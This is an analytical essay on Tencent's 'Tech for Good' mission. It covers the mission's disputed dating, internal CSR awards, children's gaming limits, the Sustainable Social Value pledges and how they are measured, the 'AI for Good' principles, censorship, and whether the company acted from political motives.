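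Journalists at the time also linked the reorganisation with a different mission. Pandaily reported that Ma had then defined Tencent's mission as bringing "quality life with digital innovation", and Zhou joked that this mission had lasted only half a year. Pandaily and Zhou disagree with Sun about how old that mission was, but neither identified Tech for Good as part of the September 2018 changes.

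Ma dated the change to 2019, writing in Tencent's *Corporate Social Responsibility Report 2019* (2020) that Tech for Good had become an integral part of the new mission and vision "last year". The South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference* also gives 2019 and connects the adoption with the anniversary.

The 2021 release is probably loosely worded. The Chinese verb 提出 can mean to propose as well as to announce, and Tencent regarded the reorganisation as a long process, which it described in November 2019 as still taking shape. On that view, the new mission was a late part of the changes that began in 2018. But September 2018 is more than a year too early as the date of adoption. Tech for Good was still a research project when Cheng presented Neo-Culture Creativity in April 2018, and it became the company's mission 19 months later.

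## What Tencent built under the name, and what critics question

Tencent began rewarding socially useful work by its staff in April 2017, nine months before it publicly launched Tech for Good. Its internal CSR award had two parts. The 创益奖 (roughly "award for creating benefit") encouraged product teams to use the company's internet skills to solve social problems and bring more people into charity. The 责任奖 ("responsibility award") encouraged departments to do more for staff, consumers, society and the environment while still earning a profit for shareholders. Within about a year, Tencent had chosen 30 projects.

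About a dozen of the 30 let users raise money through ordinary activities, such as answering questions, running to music or paying off a credit card. People taking online courses earned one point a minute, and the company gave 0.01 yuan for each point they donated, so an hour of study raised 0.6 yuan. Several of these cheap, pleasant schemes also gave people a reason to use Tencent's products more. One rewarded users with a "small sun" for viewing 20 web pages in a day, which is hard to reconcile with the worry about addiction to technology that Chen Yidan expressed in the same report.

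Other winners did deal with harm. They included parental controls for games, a WeChat tool for checking rumours, a drive to remove posts that encouraged suicide, and a version of QQ's news feed for children under 12. These projects best fit Chen's description of the award as the first call for Tech for Good. But the only consequence for a department that ignored the award was missing the chance to win a prize. In 2019 Tencent created a company-wide version with bonus money, run by its CSR and corporate culture departments. Tencent's listed criteria include a project's effects on the people concerned, its fit with national interests and its return on investment.

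Tencent's charity work, which it later counted as Tech for Good, is older than the award and would presumably have continued without a new slogan. The company had run a CSR department since 2010. In 2017 it gave its ten-year-old foundation 820 million yuan, and its staff gave 5.4 million more. Its annual giving campaign started in 2015, and users' donations to it rose from 100 million yuan that year to 800 million in 2017.

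The name is more clearly connected with a product assessment that four departments, including the Research Institute, started in 2020. They wanted to judge products on four parts of "digital responsibility": security, inclusion, health and friendliness. Health meant that a product should not harm users' bodies or minds. This is the closest Tencent came to a test for misuse, which the institute's original definition lacked. However, Tencent's description of the scheme did not include any product's score or any penalty for a bad score.

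### Limits on children's gaming

Games are a harder test of the principle than charity, because Tencent earns so much from them. The company's president, Liu Chiping, wrote in the report on 2017 that online games had created new social problems for children. He said this was why Tencent launched the Parental Guardian Platform that year to let parents supervise play.

Tencent was also under pressure. In July 2017 it limited children under 12 to one hour a day of *Honor of Kings*, and those aged 12 to 18 to two hours. Parents and teachers had complained about the game, and that same week the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused it of harming young people. Liu mentioned none of this criticism in his message and presented the controls as the company's own response.

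On 11 November 2019, Tencent promised to shut down any game without its controls. This went much further than an award, because it applied to every game and carried a penalty. But six days earlier, China's games regulator had published national rules limiting under-18s to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with no play at night. Tencent had started on its system long before, so it was not simply obeying the regulator, but a game without controls would soon have been in trouble under the new rules.

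Tencent built and ran the controls, and the state was the outside check on them. The state was not satisfied, and in August 2021 the regulator cut children's play to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, a far stricter limit than any Tencent had chosen for itself.

Children found ways around the limits, and Tencent kept adding checks to stop them. Some used their grandparents' accounts, so by 2020 any player registered as over 60 who had spent more than 1,000 yuan in a month had to pass a face scan before each further payment. Other children tricked their parents into doing the scan, so Tencent added spoken and written warnings. Rented adult accounts later became a problem too. Tencent's social value report for 2024, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024*, describes a "bomb lock", which starts a countdown to a face scan when someone logs in to one account on several devices in different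 places. The company had used it against suspected rentals eight million times. More than 80 million households used its parental control program, and over 7,500 families had received individual advice by video.

This is sustained work, and it must have cost Tencent some money and annoyed some customers. But the figures count what Tencent did and don't show how many children still get past the controls. The controls also reduce privacy, because Tencent has to check adults' faces to keep children out.

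Critics of addictive design also object that the limits do nothing for adults. Tencent's replies on addiction are almost entirely about children. A team led by Gong Hongcun studied heavy phone use among Generation Z, many of whom are now adults, in Tencent and the Centre for Governance and Sustainability's *Proceedings of Tencent* (2025). They interviewed people, drew up a questionnaire of 28 items and refined it statistically. They found that overuse had social, psychological and physical aspects, and that it was related to internet addiction but distinct from it. If they are right, a product can harm people who are far from addicted, including adults, whom age checks don't restrict.

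### Sustainable Social Value

On 19 April 2021 Tencent announced its largest commitment under the Tech for Good name, a strategy called Sustainable Social Value (SSV). Tencent combined its charity platform and CSR department into a new unit and put Chen Juhong, the vice president who had overseen Tencent News, in charge. The company promised an initial 50 billion yuan (about 7.7 billion US dollars) for basic science, education, rural development, carbon neutrality, food, energy, water, emergency response, technology for old people, and digital tools for charities.

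Tencent's executives said the pandemic had prompted the change. In 2020 they had given awards to 95 teams and nearly 12,000 employees for pandemic work, and they wanted to make such work permanent. They also argued that a company could not do social work on a large scale through donations alone. The unit would therefore start projects in small laboratories and turn the mature ones into separate studios, which were expected to support themselves eventually. Tencent would not judge the unit by ordinary business targets. This sensibly protected slow work such as basic research, but it meant the company needed another way to tell whether a project was any good.

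In August 2021 Tencent promised another 50 billion yuan for "common prosperity", President Xi Jinping's campaign to reduce inequality. The amounts the company has published since then are for quite different things, and some of the money is not Tencent's.

| Item | Yuan | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| First SSV pledge, April 2021 | 50 billion | Tencent's |
| "Common prosperity" pledge, August 2021 | 50 billion | Tencent's |
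| New Cornerstone Science Foundation | 10 billion | Tencent's |
| Second round of a programme for low-carbon technology | 200 million | Tencent's |
| Research fund for cultural relics, 2025 | 100 million | Tencent's |
| Total raised on the charity platform, in the report on 2025 | 37.4 billion | Mainly the public's |
| Research and development in 2024, for comparison | 70.7 billion | Tencent's |

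Tencent set no deadline when it announced the first pledge, and it is unclear which later programmes count toward it. The two pledges are also easy to confuse with users' donations. In *When Tech Meets Social Innovation* (2025), Caitlyn Chen, the head of SSV, cited more than 30 billion yuan of support for charity projects, which was the total of small donations by users over ten years.

Ma (2023) wrote in *Pony Ma* that investment in social value was "as important as" investment in research and development, but Tencent spent more on research and development in 2024 alone than it promised in the whole first pledge. Ma also wrote that social value should not be left to a separate department but should gradually become part of the main business. He was right, but his examples were mostly modest, such as cafés and restaurants that invite people paying with WeChat to donate a meal or a drink to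 street cleaners.

Tencent's science funding is the easiest part to check because the recipients are named. Tencent's report for 2025, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, counts 347 winners of a prize that gives each young scientist three million yuan over five years to spend as they choose. One winner, Shu Yilai, led a trial of gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness, in which 90% of the 42 participants recovered some hearing. The prize supported Shu, but Tencent deserves little credit for the therapy itself.

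Emergency response is closer to Tencent's main business. Ma traced the project to an employee who collapsed and died on a morning run. The company built a system that lets bystanders call nearby volunteers, find a defibrillator and talk to a doctor by video before the ambulance arrives. In one case in Dongguan, where the nearest ambulance was 16 minutes away, a doctor guided a man's colleagues by video until his heart was beating again. Caitlyn Chen wrote that the network had saved hundreds of lives and raised survival in the pilot cities from 2% to 17%. She did not explain which patients the two percentages cover, and survival depends heavily on whether anyone saw the person collapse.

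### Who measures the results

Tencent judges these projects by its own method, SQI (scale, quality and impact). Teams are supposed to prove quality in a small trial before they expand, and then to look for lasting effects on other organisations. The company's main example is a programme in which volunteers teach rural children online. The team tested it in nine schools and then in 200. It would expand further only if more than 90% of schools used the service again and more than 90% of volunteers were active and satisfied. The team also cut the cost per volunteer by 80%. Within three years the programme had reached over 4,500 schools.

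The order is good, since many charities expand before they know whether their idea works. But none of the measures in this example shows what the children learned. A school with no music teacher might well keep using a mediocre online class because it had nothing better. Comparing the schools with similar ones outside the programme would have been more informative.

SQI also covers only the social projects and leaves out the ordinary business that made Tencent rich, which is where the company affects people most. For its consumer services, Tencent publishes the number of user complaints, which rose from 44 million in 2023 to 186 million in 2025. A change in counting may explain part of this steep rise, and a complaint does not prove harm.

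Outside scholars have begun to study the subject, partly with Tencent's money. In November 2025 Tencent and the Centre for Governance and Sustainability at the National University of Singapore held a conference called "Technology for Good", which received 134 submissions. Zheng Wenjuan and Zhang Delin put a question mark after the slogan in the title of their paper on digital platforms and Chinese charities. Hu Lingrui and colleagues studied WeChat in a Kenyan slum and called the good it did "unintended". Tencent provided funding and jointly published the papers. Its involvement does not make the research wrong, and university staff were among the judges, but the research is not an independent evaluation of the program.

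### From Tech for Good to "AI for Good"

In its reports on 2024 and 2025, Tencent extended the principle to artificial intelligence under the name "AI for Good" (AI向善). The company calls this the necessary continuation of Tech for Good. It says that technology should start from human needs, that its abilities and values should stay in line with human well-being, and that its uses should actually help people.

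One impressive use is an AI system for cervical examinations that suggests within 20 seconds where a doctor should take a tissue sample. In the screening project that uses it, which has reached more than 700,000 women, doctors found nearly twice as many moderate or severe precancerous changes. Tencent credits the AI with only part of the improvement, which is fair because the project also trained doctors. Tencent doesn't give a false-alarm rate alongside this figure, which matters because false alarms in screening lead to unnecessary procedures.

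For risks, the company relies on five principles for responsible AI:

- AI should serve humanity.
- Tencent will keep improving how it manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and the risk of misuse.
- It will look for dangers during development, release and use, set safety "red lines", and respond quickly when something goes wrong.
- It will tell users what AI can and cannot do, with explanations or labels.
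- It will work with others on industry standards.

The third principle could bind the company if Tencent published the red lines. Tencent does not list them beside the principles, or explain which test a model must pass before release or who could stop one that failed. Ma compares AI safety to the guardrails and signs on a road, but outsiders, unlike drivers, cannot see where Tencent has put its guardrails.

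Liu Chiping made a more original argument in the report on 2025. A badly conceived charity project does limited damage, he wrote, but an AI system on a large platform can repeat the same mistake very quickly. He therefore wanted the people affected to help define the problem and design the solution. Otherwise, AI would only make distribution "smarter". This is a safeguard against well-meant but useless technology, though it would be stronger if the people consulted could also refuse it.

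There is little sign of outside review. Tencent writes that good AI needs legal regulation and supervision by society as well as self-discipline. Its note on how it prepared the report names four sets of reporting standards and says that the data come from its own documents and statistics or from public information, but does not mention an outside auditor. Tencent has built many working products under AI for Good, but the rules are still mostly self-imposed.

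### Censorship and political pressure

Tencent's texts on Tech for Good address censorship less than any other criticism. WeChat removes posts at the request of the Chinese authorities. In 2020, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that WeChat also monitored files and images sent between accounts registered outside China, and used them to build up the blacklists it applied to users registered in China. Tencent replied that content shared among its international users was private.

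In its report on 2024, Tencent lists its part in the internet regulator's "Qinglang" (clear and bright) campaigns as an achievement, including a clean-up of irregular and uncivil language. For 2017, the company reported blocking more than 500 million rumours on WeChat and punishing about 180,000 public accounts. Many of those rumours were probably false health scares, and blocking them does some good. But the same system can block true reports that officials dislike, and Tencent did not break down the total.

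Tencent answers concerns about monitoring mainly with its privacy principles, in which it promises to collect only the data it needs, explain its policies in plain language and protect the secrecy of users' communications in line with the law. Like S.Y. Lau's standard on privacy, these principles cover how a business treats its customers but not demands from the state. A principle about the good use of technology should address those demands too.

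The other political objection concerns Tencent's motive. The company announced SSV nine days after China's market regulator fined its rival Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position. It made its "common prosperity" pledge within a day of a speech by Xi on the subject. When Ma spoke about Tech for Good at an AI conference in Shanghai, the South China Morning Post called the phrase a slogan and noted that he avoided mentioning the crackdown on technology companies. The fields Tencent chose, such as rural development and carbon neutrality, were also government priorities, and its executives wrote openly about responding to the country's needs.

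Ma gives a different account of the motive, at least for AI. In the report on 2024, he wrote that AI for Good came from the company's own drive to develop the technology, not from an outside demand. Tencent's history partly supports him, because the company had run a foundation for more than a decade before the crackdown. But it made both of its 2021 pledges while the government was punishing its competitors, and each was about 60 times the 820 million yuan it gave the foundation in 2017, even if Tencent meant to spread the money over many years.
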